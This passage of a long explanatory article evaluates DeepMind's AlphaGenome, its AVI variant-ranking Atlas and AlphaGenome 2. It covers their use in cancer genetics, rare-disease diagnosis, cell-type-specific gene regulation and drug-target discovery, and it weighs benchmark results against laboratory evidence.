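Further experiments, including silencing the element with CRISPR, linked it to *ZFP36L2*, a gene that restrains tumour growth. Mutations in this enhancer lower the gene's activity. The team ran the final experiments on only a few candidates, so other elements on the list may matter too.

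Jenkac and colleagues conclude that statistics can identify regions worth testing, but only experiments can show which ones work. AlphaGenome might help researchers choose which mutations in those regions to test by predicting which will change activity. The roughly 737 tested mutations that had no effect would be as useful for judging the model as the 178 that did, since the *TAL1* case provides little evidence of its false-positive rate.

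### Inherited cancer risk

People can also inherit non-coding variants that make cancer slightly more likely, and the search for these has the same problems as other GWAS research. *A pan-cancer regulatory atlas of 6,983 GWAS variants prioritizes recurrent regulatory annotations* (2026) applies AlphaGenome to variants associated with 23 types of cancer. Researchers can use the scores to choose experiments, but many of the variants probably just lie near the causal ones.

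In *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a GWAS of 73,149 colorectal cancer patients and 112,467 other people with eQTL data from the gut and blood, and selected four genes: *SMAD9*, *FADS1*, *MAP3K2* and *ACTR1B*. They ran AlphaGenome on variants at those locations only after they had chosen the genes.

Their cutoff was also lenient. They counted quantile scores beyond ±0.90, a level that about one in ten common variants reaches on any given track. They call this the developers' recommended threshold, but a member of DeepMind's team has told users that there is no recommended threshold.

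In the laboratory, Hu and colleagues compared both versions of a variant at each location. They found the clearest effects at *SMAD9* and *FADS1*, and the *FADS1* effect depended on the type of cell. The variants at *MAP3K2* and *ACTR1B* had no detectable effect in the cells tested. At *SMAD9* and *FADS1*, cell lines with more copies of the alternative version also had less of the protein, with correlations of −0.985 and −0.995. However, these correlations come from only four cell lines, three cancerous and one not, which differ in many other ways.

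The experiments are better evidence for a role for *SMAD9* than for AlphaGenome's accuracy. At some locations, Hu and colleagues tested a different variant from the one they had scored with the model, so the results there neither confirm nor refute its prediction.

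## Does it find the variant behind a rare inherited disease?

Rare inherited diseases should suit AlphaGenome better than heart disease or depression, because a single variant often causes them and its effect on the gene is usually large. That variant is hard to find because a patient's genome differs from the reference at more than 4 million places, and one family has too few members for a GWAS. Geneticists discard variants that are common in healthy people, compare the patient's DNA with the parents', and look for damage to genes that fit the symptoms. They start with protein-coding variants, whose effects are easiest to work out. If none of these explains the illness, they search non-coding DNA, where there are many more candidates and less evidence about each.

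Introns are a good place to look for disease-causing variants. Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity on a patient-derived cohort* that variants deep inside introns cause a substantial share of the inherited retinal diseases that remain unsolved after a search of the exons.

A laboratory may also find the right variant but be unable to prove that it causes the disease. *Diagnostic Yield of Comprehensive Reanalysis After Nondiagnostic Short-Read Genome Sequencing in Infants*, a study of unexplained epilepsy, reported nine new diagnoses. Three came from variants that the first report had listed as uncertain. One was near a splice site in the gene *UFC1*. RNA from the infant's blood showed that 113 of 334 reads skipped an exon, which helped the team reclassify the variant as likely pathogenic, meaning it very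 probably causes the disease. This check works only for genes that are active in blood.

### Small leads on splicing

Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome's splicing predictions on ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record whether they consider a variant pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign. They grouped the variants by distance from the nearest splice site. The more distant group also included synonymous variants, which change a letter in coding DNA without changing the protein. The table gives the auPRC for these tests and for the laboratory experiment with artificial genes described earlier.

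| Test | AlphaGenome | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| ClinVar: intronic variants more than 6 letters from a splice site, synonymous ones more than 3 letters away | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| ClinVar: variants closer to a splice site | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Laboratory splicing experiment | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

AlphaGenome lost only one of the 26 variant tests, the laboratory experiment, and by a small margin. Its two wins on ClinVar were just as narrow, so a laboratory that already uses a good splicing program probably wouldn't get many more diagnoses by switching to AlphaGenome.

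A good score on such a test can also mislead readers about how a program would perform on a patient's genome. Shitik and colleagues assembled 103 candidate variants from patients and 103 benign ones. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of harmful variants and 1 percent of harmless ones. On a set like theirs, it would flag about 93 harmful variants and one harmless one. In a patient with one harmful variant among 20,000 rare intronic ones, it would flag about 200 harmless variants, and it would miss the harmful one in 10 percent of such patients.

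### Nine billion predictions

In September 2026, DeepMind released AlphaGenome Atlas, a database of predictions that researchers can search in a web browser. The team replaced each of the roughly 3 billion letters of the reference genome with each of the three alternatives and scored every change. At one second per variant, this would take a single processor about 285 years. The team also scored more than 100 million short insertions and deletions that people in large genetic databases carry.

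The Atlas contains about 27,000 predictions per variant on average, according to Switzerland Omics (2026), a website that reviewed the Atlas's technical paper. The predictions cover the same kinds of measurement as AlphaGenome, in hundreds of tissues and cell types. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, said in Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* that the Atlas would simplify his laboratory's work because "we literally can just look up everything."

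Nobody can read 27,000 numbers for each of several thousand candidates, so the Atlas also gives every variant an AVI score. A small neural network calculates it from 18 inputs:

| Source | Inputs | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome | 10 | Predicted effects on chromatin, transcription factor binding, RNA, splicing and DNA folding |
| AlphaMissense | 1 | Harm from changing one amino acid, a building block of a protein |
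| Protein annotations | 3 | A premature stop or shifted reading frame, a lost start, a lost stop |
| Conservation | 2 | How little the position has changed, in alignments of 470 and 241 genomes |
| Type of variant | 2 | Whether it is an insertion or a deletion |

AlphaMissense is an earlier DeepMind model for protein-coding variants. It predicts a kind of damage that AlphaGenome does not, so AVI can rank coding and non-coding variants together.

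DeepMind trained AVI on variant frequencies from gnomAD, a large database of human genetic variation, not on patients' diagnoses. The team labelled variants with a frequency below 0.1 percent "impactful" and more common ones "neutral", since natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare. Many of these labels must be wrong, because most rare variants are harmless and are rare only because they arose recently. The network can still learn which features are more typical of rare variants. Some letter changes happen more often than others regardless of harm, so the team matched the two groups by the type of change and the letters on either side.

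Training on frequency suits the search for severe childhood disorders, because selection acts strongly against the variants that cause them.

For a single-letter variant, the raw score has this form:

raw score = Σ (*gᵢ* + *vᵢ*) × *xᵢ* + constants

Here *xᵢ* is one of the 16 biological inputs, *gᵢ* is a fixed weight that applies to every variant, and *vᵢ* is an extra weight that the network computes for this variant from all its inputs. For example, the network might give a splicing prediction more weight when the position is also conserved. The released score averages the outputs of six such networks.

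DeepMind then converts the raw score into a rank among all possible single-letter changes:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of changes that score at least as high)

An AVI of 10 puts a variant in the top 10 percent, 20 in the top 1 percent, and 30 in the top 0.1 percent. These are ranks, so an AVI of 20 does not mean that a variant is 99 percent likely to cause disease.

### Breaking a score into its causes

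The Atlas also shows how much each input contributed to a score. It uses SHAP, which adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages over the possible orders. Suppose a score depends only on splicing and conservation. It is 0 with typical values for both, 3 with only the variant's real splicing value, 1 with only its real conservation value, and 6 with both. Splicing adds 3 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, for an average of 4. Conservation adds 1 or 3, for an average of 2. The two contributions add up to the full score of 6, and splicing accounts for 67 percent of it.

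A researcher can use a breakdown like this to choose which experiment to run. If most of the score comes from splicing, the obvious next step is to look for altered RNA, but a score that comes mostly from conservation gives little indication of what to test. The percentages describe how AVI reached its score, and they are only as reliable as the predictions behind it.

### How many candidates remain

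Ranking 9 billion changes still leaves many near the top. The table shows how many variants would pass each of two AVI cutoffs if each group scored like a random sample of all possible changes. The number of rare variants is hypothetical. The 70 new mutations, which are those found in a child but in neither parent, are a typical number.

| Group | Single-letter variants | Top 1% (AVI 20 or more) | Top 0.1% (AVI 30 or more) |
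|---|---|---|---|
| All possible changes | 9 billion | 90 million | 9 million |
| One person's variants | 4 million | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| That person's rare variants | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| New mutations | 70 | 0.7 | 0.07 |

The figures for one person's variants are too high, because most of those variants are common and AVI learned to give common variants low scores. Even so, the score alone would leave far too many candidates for a laboratory to test. It is much more useful after other filters have shortened the list. If doctors suspect a new mutation and can sequence both parents, they can consider only the variants that neither parent carries. The average child would have fewer than one of these in the top 1 percent, so any that scores that high deserves a close look.

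The cutoffs are also stricter for non-coding variants than they appear. About 108 million of the 9 billion possible changes are in coding sequence. If half of those were in the top 1 percent, which requires an AVI of at least 20, they would take 54 million of the 90 million places, leaving room for only about 0.4 percent of non-coding changes.

### AVI against other rankings

DeepMind's partners in the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare disorders, tested AVI on patients whose causal variant they already knew. AVI placed that variant among the patient's top 50 candidates 29.5 percent of the time, while CADD, an older score that also combines many kinds of evidence, did so 12.5 percent of the time (Kahn, 2026, *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion mutations*). A laboratory that checked the top 50 candidates for each of these patients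 would therefore find the cause more than twice as often with AVI as with CADD, but would still miss it in about 70 percent of them.

Google DeepMind also compared AVI with other methods on ClinVar, one class of variant at a time. The strongest rival was usually GPN-Star, a model that learns from the genomes of humans and related species which letters evolution has preserved. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* describes it. The figures are auPRCs:

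| Class of variant | AVI | Next best or better |
|---|---|---|
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star) |
| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
| In the RNA after the protein instructions (3′ UTR) | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star) |
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star) |
| In the RNA before the protein instructions (5′ UTR) | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star) |

AVI's advantage is largest for non-coding and synonymous variants, where AlphaGenome should help most. But for intronic and synonymous variants, a splicing program would be harder to beat than GPN-Star or CADD. When Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with splicing programs on ClinVar, the best of them came within 0.02 of AlphaGenome's score. Much of AVI's lead on intronic variants therefore probably comes from including a good splicing prediction, which SpliceAI or Pangolin might have supplied nearly as well.

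ClinVar's labels also draw on some of the same evidence as the programs tested against them. Switzerland Omics points out that laboratories use population frequency, conservation and existing predictions when they classify variants. A laboratory may call a variant benign because many healthy people carry it, and AVI learned from frequency too. AVI and the laboratory can then agree even though neither has measured what the variant does.

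Experiments avoid this problem. In saturation genome editing, researchers make every possible single-letter change in part of a gene, in its natural place in living cells, and measure how well the cells function. The Atlas paper used ten such experiments that were not used in training, and AVI's ranking agreed best with the measurements in eight of them. These results are better evidence than ClinVar that AVI can recognise harmful changes, at least in the genes tested.

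### How a mixed test inflates a score

Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026), in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*, found a different problem with claims of high accuracy across the whole genome. Harmful variants are much more common in some parts of genes than in others, so a program can score well by identifying which part of a gene a variant is in, even if it can't tell harmful variants from harmless ones within that part.

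Here is an invented test with 200 variants and a program that gives every splice-site variant a score of 1 and every 5′ UTR variant a score of 0:

| Location | Harmful | Harmless | Program's score | auROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice site | 90 | 10 | 1 for all | 0.50 |
| 5′ UTR | 10 | 90 | 0 for all | 0.50 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | Mixed | 0.90 |

Within each location, the program does no better than guessing. In the combined test, a randomly chosen harmful variant scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 81 percent of the time and ties with it 18 percent of the time. With ties counted as half, the auROC is 0.90.

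Lin, a physician who worked in Brandes's laboratory, found nearly this pattern with Evo 2, a large DNA language model. *學習全基因體定序分析與臨床應用* (林, 2025), Lin's Chinese-language account of that year, describes how Evo 2 rated splice variants as likely to be harmful and 5′ UTR variants as likely to be harmless, whatever their actual effects. Within each group, its scores for harmful and harmless variants overlapped heavily, but combining the groups made it look accurate. Different models were best for different groups, so Lin advises choosing a model to suit the kind of variant.

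This effect applies only partly to AVI's ClinVar results. DeepMind reported each class separately, so AVI could not have reached those figures by telling introns from 5′ UTRs. But the classes are broad. If "intronic" includes both variants right next to a splice site, which are often harmful, and variants thousands of letters away, which seldom are, a program could score well by measuring the distance to the splice site. "Protein-altering" likewise combines changes that cut a protein short with changes to one amino acid, and AVI has a separate input for the first kind. Avsec and colleagues reduced the problem in their own splicing test by separating variants near splice sites from the rest.

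The GREGoR test mixed all kinds of variants, as a patient's genome does. If splice-site variants are usually more dangerous, a program that ranks a whole genome should put them higher. The inflated figure is misleading when a doctor already knows that a variant is at a splice site and wants to find out whether it is harmful.

### A hidden splice site in *DNM1*

The best-documented diagnosis made with the Atlas concerns *DNM1*, a gene that nerve cells need to signal to one another. Faults in it can cause epileptic encephalopathy, a severe form of epilepsy that also impairs development. Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues used AVI to re-rank the variants of patients who were still undiagnosed after earlier analyses. In one patient with epileptic encephalopathy, the new ranking led them to a variant in an intron of *DNM1*.

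Splicing accounted for 69 percent of the variant's score. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site just before an exon that cells use mainly in the brain. The cell would then start the exon too early and make a protein with 13 extra amino acids. Earlier RNA sequencing had been inconclusive because it was done on blood, where cells hardly use this exon.

To check the prediction, the team changed a stretch of 265 letters around the site in every possible way, put the resulting 796 variants into five cell lines, and measured how often the cells used the false splice site. The patient's variant had the predicted effect, as did some nearby variants. The team then reclassified the patient's variant as likely pathogenic.

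This success depended less on AlphaGenome than it might seem. The infant epilepsy study that diagnosed the *UFC1* case, published in February 2026, describes what is probably the same *DNM1* variant. It changes a G to an A 41 letters before the brain exon. Introns normally end in AG, and the new A could form an AG with the letter after it. The exon would then begin 39 letters early, and 39 letters code for exactly 13 amino acids. In that study, SpliceAI had already scored the false site higher than the normal one. The first laboratory report had also listed the variant, but as uncertain.

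The programs also performed almost equally well at identifying which of the 796 variants in the experiment altered splicing. Measured by auPRC, SpliceAI (0.940) and Pangolin (0.939) were barely behind AlphaGenome's splicing score (0.943). The Atlas may still have helped the Broad team notice the variant, since it ranks splicing variants alongside every other kind. But the diagnosis became convincing only after the experiment, and a SpliceAI user would have had good reason to run the same experiment.

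### An outside test on the Rh blood group

Researchers in Boston, working independently of DeepMind, tested AlphaGenome on *RHD*, the gene that makes blood Rh-positive. Rh-positive blood can cause a dangerous reaction in an Rh-negative patient, and blood banks increasingly read donors' genes to find suitable matches. Coding DNA alone is not always enough to determine a donor's Rh type. The researchers cite a study of 2,493 apparently Rh-negative donors in China, in which up to 25 percent had non-coding changes, mostly affecting splicing.

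In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, the team scored non-coding variants in and around *RHD* to find ones that should lower the gene's activity. They favoured rare variants from population databases that nobody had studied in detail. They then edited K562 cells, a leukaemia line in which *RHD* is active, using base editing, a form of CRISPR that changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands.

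The team edited two sites 12 letters apart, one predicted to have a strong effect and the other a weak one. Editing the first lowered *RHD* activity, measured as RNA and as protein on the cell surface, while editing the second had a much smaller effect. This is useful evidence because the team changed the DNA in its natural place and the predictions came first, whereas DeepMind already knew the answer in the *TAL1* case.

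Two sites are too few to estimate how often AlphaGenome is right. Both are close to the start of the gene, where AlphaGenome's predictions are most reliable. The base editor also changed other letters near the first site, and AlphaGenome predicted that those changes would lower *RHD* activity too. The experiment therefore supports the prediction for the whole edited stretch more strongly than for the single letter.

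Switzerland Omics calls for a much larger test of the same kind. Researchers would choose uncertain variants with several predicted mechanisms and record the predicted direction and size of each effect before measuring it in suitable cells. The test would include variants in distant enhancers, which neither the *DNM1* nor the *RHD* experiment covers.

### From a high score to a diagnosis

DeepMind's scientists advise against relying on the Atlas alone. Avsec told Kahn that AlphaGenome works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers, and that researchers should not treat the predictions as "the universal truth." He said they are less accurate overall than AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure. According to the Atlas paper, the model also has a limited ability to capture indirect effects. For example, if a variant reduces the amount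 of a transcription factor, the activity of genes on other chromosomes may change, but AlphaGenome bases its predictions only on the DNA around the variant.

In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute says the Atlas "looks like a great resource." The article describes him as uninvolved, though DeepMind thanks him in its announcement among the people who gave support or feedback. Martin Kircher, a geneticist who helped develop CADD, told *Nature* that the Atlas will not replace experiments or the assessment of individual cases.

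Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use." Validation would require, among other things, a way to convert its scores into evidence about a patient. Lin describes how diagnostic guidelines are moving towards a calculation of this kind:

odds after = odds before × (share of harmful variants with such a score ÷ share of harmless variants with such a score)

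Suppose 20 percent of harmful variants in some class have an AVI above 30, but only 1 percent of harmless ones do. A score above 30 then multiplies the odds by 20. A variant that was 10 percent likely to be the cause, based on the patient's symptoms and family history, becomes 69 percent likely, and one that was 1 percent likely becomes 17 percent likely. Neither reaches the roughly 90 percent that laboratories usually require before they call a variant likely pathogenic.

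The shares in this formula have to come from variants with known effects, and each class of variant may need its own shares because of the problem Lu and colleagues found. Lin adds that doctors must choose a prediction program before they see its results, because picking whichever one gives the strongest evidence makes the calculated odds too high. A doctor could make the same mistake within the Atlas by searching 27,000 predictions for the one that best fits the patient's disease.

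## Can it tell which cell type a variant affects?

Many of the Atlas's 27,000 predictions per variant are for the same kind of measurement in different cell types. Choosing the right cell type is a large part of explaining a disease, because a variant can raise a gene's activity in one type of immune cell and have no effect in another. A laboratory that tests a causal variant in the wrong cell type may see no effect and rule the variant out.

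### Effects that pooled samples hide

Most older data on gene activity are bulk measurements, which pool the RNA from all the cells in a piece of tissue or a tube of blood. Pooling dilutes any effect limited to a few cells. If a gene is normally equally active in all the cells, and a variant doubles its RNA in a cell type that makes up 5 percent of the sample, the total rises by only 5 percent. If a variant raises the gene's activity in B cells and lowers it in T cells, the total may not change.

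Single-cell sequencing measures the RNA of each cell separately, so researchers can sort the cells by type and look for eQTLs in each. *Single-cell eQTL mapping identifies cell type-specific genetic control of autoimmune disease* did this with about 1.27 million blood cells from 982 healthy people. It found 26,597 independent eQTLs near the genes they affect in 14 cell types, and most had effects specific to a cell type. Some effects changed as B cells matured, so a variant's effect may depend on a cell's state as well as its type.

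Even large bulk studies miss many eQTLs that single-cell data can reveal. *Federated single cell QTL meta analysis reveals novel disease mechanisms* (2026) combined single-cell data from 2,032 people, and 42 percent of the eQTLs it found were missing from a bulk study of 43,301 blood samples. The missing eQTLs also overlapped more strongly with disease locations from GWAS, so bulk data may be especially likely to miss the eQTLs that matter for disease.

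The largest dataset of this kind is TenK10K, whose first phase combines the whole genomes of 1,925 people with RNA from more than 5 million of their blood cells. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases* uses 154,932 common-variant eQTLs from it, across 28 immune cell types. A companion study of 1,042 donors, *Genetic regulation of cell type–specific chromatin accessibility shapes immune function and disease*, found 243,273 associations between a variant and how open a stretch of chromatin is, and classed 60 percent of them as specific to a cell type.

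Such percentages probably overstate the differences between cell types. If a study has 1,000 T cells from each donor but only ten cells of a rare type, it can detect a weak effect in the T cells and miss the same effect in the rare cells.

### What the first model missed

The first AlphaGenome predicts well how active a gene is overall, but that can hide a weakness. In this invented example, a model predicts each gene's average activity and ignores the cell type:

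| Gene | Liver, measured | Liver, predicted | Neurons, measured | Neurons, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A model can rank genes perfectly by expression within each cell type without predicting how a gene's expression differs between liver and neurons. Avsec and colleagues therefore also tested how well AlphaGenome predicts differences in a gene's expression between cell types. It did 14.7 percent better than Borzoi, but a gain like that can start from a low base, since going from 0.40 to 0.46, for example, is an improvement of about 15 percent. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that these differences remain hard to predict.

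Part of the reason is the training data, which came entirely from bulk samples. A GTEx tissue track averages over many kinds of cell, while a cell line is a single kind that has adapted to growing in a dish. The published catalogue of tracks also has gaps. When Hu and colleagues studied colorectal cancer variants, they found no colon track for the sites where RNA copies begin, so they used all 546 human tracks of that type and checked that those closest to gut tissue agreed with the pooled result. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* used predictions for A549, a lung cancer line. This suited the paper's experiments, but a lung contains dozens of cell types.

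The design contributes too, because all the tracks share one description of the DNA, which has to hold everything that distinguishes hundreds of cell types. The model also has no output for cell types outside its catalogue. *MUSS* (2026) presents a competing single-cell model and compares it with the first AlphaGenome, fitted with a new output layer that was trained on some cell types and applied to others. The layer's only input was a description of each gene's DNA, which is the same in every cell of the body, so the layer had no information about the new cell types.

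The *BEND 2.0* test of artificial enhancers also showed that cell types are hard to separate. Models had to pick enhancers for 16 patterns, each with two or three cell types "on" and the rest "off". The score rose with activity in the weakest "on" type and fell with activity in the strongest "off" type. AlphaGenome's average score was negative, which suggests that its picks were often more active in some "off" type than in one of the "on" types. The benchmark may understate its ability, because each enhancer sat in a window of 16,384 letters that was otherwise blank.

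### How AlphaGenome 2 uses the cell type

Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced DeepMind's successor model in *AlphaGenome 2* on 11 November 2026. Like the first version, it takes about 1 million letters of DNA and a label for human or mouse. The user also specifies a condition, which can be a tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state.

The model represents each condition as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Conditions that use DNA in similar ways can end up with similar numbers. The embedding then adjusts the network's description of the DNA in layers throughout the model, starting with the earliest. Layers of this kind usually first bring each value *x* to a standard scale and then apply:

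adjusted value = *a*(condition) × *x* + *b*(condition)

The network computes *a* and *b* from the embedding. Suppose *x* is 2 where the DNA closely matches the motif of PU.1, the transcription factor that acts at the *ETS2* enhancer in macrophages. For macrophages, *a* might be 1.5 and *b* zero, which gives 3. For neurons, which hardly use PU.1, *a* might be 0.1, which gives 0.2. The later layers that connect the enhancer to a promoter therefore receive a strong signal in the macrophage run and almost none in the neuron run. The first AlphaGenome makes these connections once for all cell types and separates the cell types only at the end.

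Gayoso and colleagues write that earlier models had used either single-cell training data or conditions of this kind, but that neither alone had clearly improved predictions of variant effects. They attribute AlphaGenome 2's gains to combining early adjustment with much broader data.

The first model predicts all its tracks in one run, but the new design of AlphaGenome 2 means it has to process the DNA again for each condition. Comparing a variant across 300 cell types would take 300 pairs of runs.

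Users can combine any condition with any type of measurement. If a cell type has RNA data but no chromatin data, the model can still predict its open chromatin, using what it learned from cell types that have both. It also predicts DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the DNA itself, which the first version did not cover. These predictions are most useful where nobody has made the measurement, but without that measurement nobody can check them.

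### Training on single cells

DeepMind kept the bulk data and added 3,977 single-cell tracks from 36 human and mouse studies. A single cell yields too little RNA or open DNA for a reliable track, so each of these tracks pools many cells of the same type into what researchers call a pseudobulk. Unlike a bulk sample, a pseudobulk leaves out neighbouring cell types. The methylation data cover 185 human conditions.

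In the first of four training stages, DeepMind trained eight copies of the model from different random starts. In the second, it froze most of each network and refined only the condition embeddings and the layers that use them. In the third, it distilled the eight copies into one student model, as it had done with 64 teachers for the first version.

The last stage lets the model handle cells outside its catalogue. DeepMind froze the student and trained a separate network, the cell encoder, on samples from a collection of 107 million human cell profiles. Each profile records how much RNA a cell contains from each gene. The encoder learned to turn a profile into an embedding that the frozen model can use. A researcher can therefore run single-cell profiles from a patient through the encoder and use the model to predict variant effects in those cells' state, without retraining anything.

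Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, describes a demonstration in which the model distinguished activated T cells from resting ones, using data it had not seen before from a study of an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. The model also predicted that a variant linked to severe disease disrupts gene activity more in the activated cells. 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, reports that Sarah Teichmann, a co-founder of the Human Cell Atlas, considers this ability to adapt to new data the most exciting part of AlphaGenome 2.

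Telling activated cells from resting ones is weak evidence by itself, because the encoder receives the cells' RNA, which differs between the two states. The variant prediction is more informative because the RNA profile does not show what would happen if a letter of DNA changed. A laboratory could test this prediction by comparing activated T cells with and without the variant. Because the encoder uses only RNA, it could not distinguish two cell states with the same RNA but different chromatin.

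### The TenK10K test

The main test of variant effects in specific cells uses eQTLs from TenK10K, an outside project, but DeepMind ran the comparison. It measured how many of the probable causal eQTLs in 28 immune cell types each model could recover at 90 percent precision, meaning that nine out of ten variants the model flags are causal.

AlphaGenome 2 recovered 30 percent and the first AlphaGenome 16 percent. According to 文婷, DeepMind had first retrained the older model on single-cell data, so the comparison was fairer than one with the version that researchers download. AlphaGenome 2 also outperformed specialised models trained on the datasets used for testing. For every 1,000 causal eQTLs, the results work out as follows:

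| | AlphaGenome 2 | First AlphaGenome, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Causal eQTLs recovered | 300 | 160 |
| Causal eQTLs missed | 700 | 840 |
| Non-causal variants flagged | 33 | 18 |

The 700 missed eQTLs scored too low to be distinguished from non-causal variants at this level of confidence, but the predictions are not necessarily wrong. Some of these variants may have small effects or lie far from the gene, where the first model also did badly. For others, the eQTL study may have picked the wrong variant because of linkage disequilibrium. Lowering the cutoff would recover more of the missed eQTLs but also produce more false leads.

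The 90 percent precision may not hold in a credible set, because precision depends on the ratio of non-causal to causal variants. If the test had equal numbers of each, the model would have flagged about 3.3 percent of the non-causal ones. In a credible set with one causal variant and 22 others, it would then flag 0.30 causal and 0.73 non-causal variants on average, so only 29 percent of the flagged variants would be causal. If the test instead had nine non-causal variants for each causal one, that figure would be 79 percent.

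The score for predicting the direction of the effect also rose, from 23 to 43 percent. 文婷 describes these figures as the ability to judge whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. They are probably the share of eQTLs for which each model could give a direction at a fixed high level of accuracy, like the 41 percent that the first AlphaGenome achieved on GTEx eQTLs. If so, AlphaGenome 2 still gives no confident direction for more than half of the eQTLs. The figures cannot be the share of directions that each model got right, because guessing would get about 50 percent right.

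Blood is also a favourable tissue for testing because it is easy to collect, so immune cells are well represented in single-cell data. A good result there is encouraging for autoimmune disease, but it is much weaker evidence about performance in neurons or heart muscle, where few studies have enough donors for a comparable test.

### Enhancer links and 7 million variants

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 links distant enhancers to their genes better than any earlier method, including specialised single-cell models. They used it to predict these links across the genome in hundreds of human cell types.

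These links are harder to verify than the benchmark result might suggest. Gayoso and colleagues note that experiments that edit DNA in its natural place have covered only a limited number of locations, in cells that are easy to work with. The catalogue therefore applies the method to hundreds of cell types, although researchers have checked it in only a few.

DeepMind also published scores for nearly 7 million variants, chosen because they are common or associated with a trait. A geneticist with a credible set can look up each candidate and see which genes it is predicted to affect, in which direction and in which cells. The collection is more useful for GWAS than for rare disease, because a variant found in one family will usually be missing and the researcher would have to run the model. Scoring all 9 billion variants in the Atlas in 300 conditions with AlphaGenome 2 would take 2.7 trillion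 comparisons.

A researcher can first choose the cell types likely to be involved in the disease, using evidence such as where its GWAS variants overlap open chromatin, and then check whether the variant's predicted effect is stronger in those cell types than in others. Choosing them beforehand helps avoid settling on whichever cell type fits a favourite theory.

### Outside tests and remaining gaps

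DeepMind ran all the AlphaGenome 2 tests described here, and no outside group appears to have repeated the TenK10K comparison by early December 2026, less than a month after the release. *MUSS* and *BEND 2.0* appeared in November, but they tested the first model. The *AlphaGenome 2* entry in Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, lists the new model as available only through the API, with no released weights. Outside researchers can therefore check its predictions against new experiments, but they cannot retrain it or remove parts to find out what produces the gains. The terms also forbid them to train other models on its output.

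Some limits of the first model remain. Predicting a whole person's gene activity and predicting a variant's indirect effects on genes elsewhere in the genome are still open problems. The study of 982 people found 990 eQTLs with such indirect effects.

A variant can also change how many cells of a given type a person has. The study of 2,032 people found clear evidence of this effect at three locations in the genome and suggestive evidence at 65. AlphaGenome 2 predicts what happens inside a given type of cell, so it would miss a variant that causes disease by reducing the number of those cells.

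A lack of data from some ancestries affects the model less directly than a lack of data from some cell types. The model works from the DNA sequence, so it can score a variant from any population, and a transcription factor binds the same motif in everyone. The first AlphaGenome predicted the size of chromatin accessibility effects well for variants studied in people of African ancestry, which is good evidence that its chromatin predictions are not limited to Europeans. But GTEx donors are mostly of European ancestry, so a variant that is common only in a little-studied population may have no measured effect to compare with the prediction. If its effect depends on a nearby variant that is also common in that population, a score calculated on the reference genome could be wrong, and researchers would have no eQTL data to reveal the error.

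## Can it lead to drug targets?

A drug target is the molecule a drug acts on, usually a protein. Once researchers know which gene a variant affects, in which direction and in which cells, they can start to look for a treatment. When the *Nature* paper came out, Carl de Boer of the University of British Columbia, who did not work on AlphaGenome, described a route in which the model identifies the affected gene and what happens to it, and somebody then develops a drug to counteract the effect. Natasha Latysheva of DeepMind made a more modest claim, telling The Independent that the predictions could add "another piece of the puzzle for the discovery of drug targets".

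### From a variant to a medicine

De Boer's route has more links than it seems, and AlphaGenome can help with only some of them.

| Link | What AlphaGenome can offer | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| The causal variant | A ranking of the candidates | Fine-mapping and laboratory tests |
| The gene it affects | A predicted change for each gene nearby | Edits to the variant or its enhancer in living cells |
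| The direction | More activity or less | The variant's effect on disease risk, from a GWAS |
| The cell type | Predictions for many cell types | Experiments in the likely ones |
| A protein that a drug can reach | Nothing | Chemistry and protein structures |
| Safety | A rough idea of where else the gene is active | Animal studies and clinical trials |
| Benefit to patients | Nothing | Clinical trials |

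Most of the time and money in drug development goes to steps that AlphaGenome cannot help with. According to the 2026 review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a successful drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than 2 billion US dollars to develop. About half of failures happen because the drug does not work well enough, and about a quarter because it is unsafe. A drug may not work because its developers chose a gene that does not drive the disease, a mistake AlphaGenome could help them avoid.

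### How much genetic evidence helps

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much it matters to choose a gene with a genetic link to the disease. They collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. A pairing had genetic support if independent studies had linked the same gene to the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated:

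relative success = share of supported pairings that succeed ÷ share of unsupported pairings that succeed

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trials to approval as those without it. At that ratio, if 9 percent of unsupported programmes reach the market, about 23 percent of supported ones do, and the rest still fail. Most of the genetic evidence appeared after the programmes had begun, so the companies' enthusiasm for genetics probably does not explain the difference. Trials that stop early also tend to lack genetic support, according to *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*.

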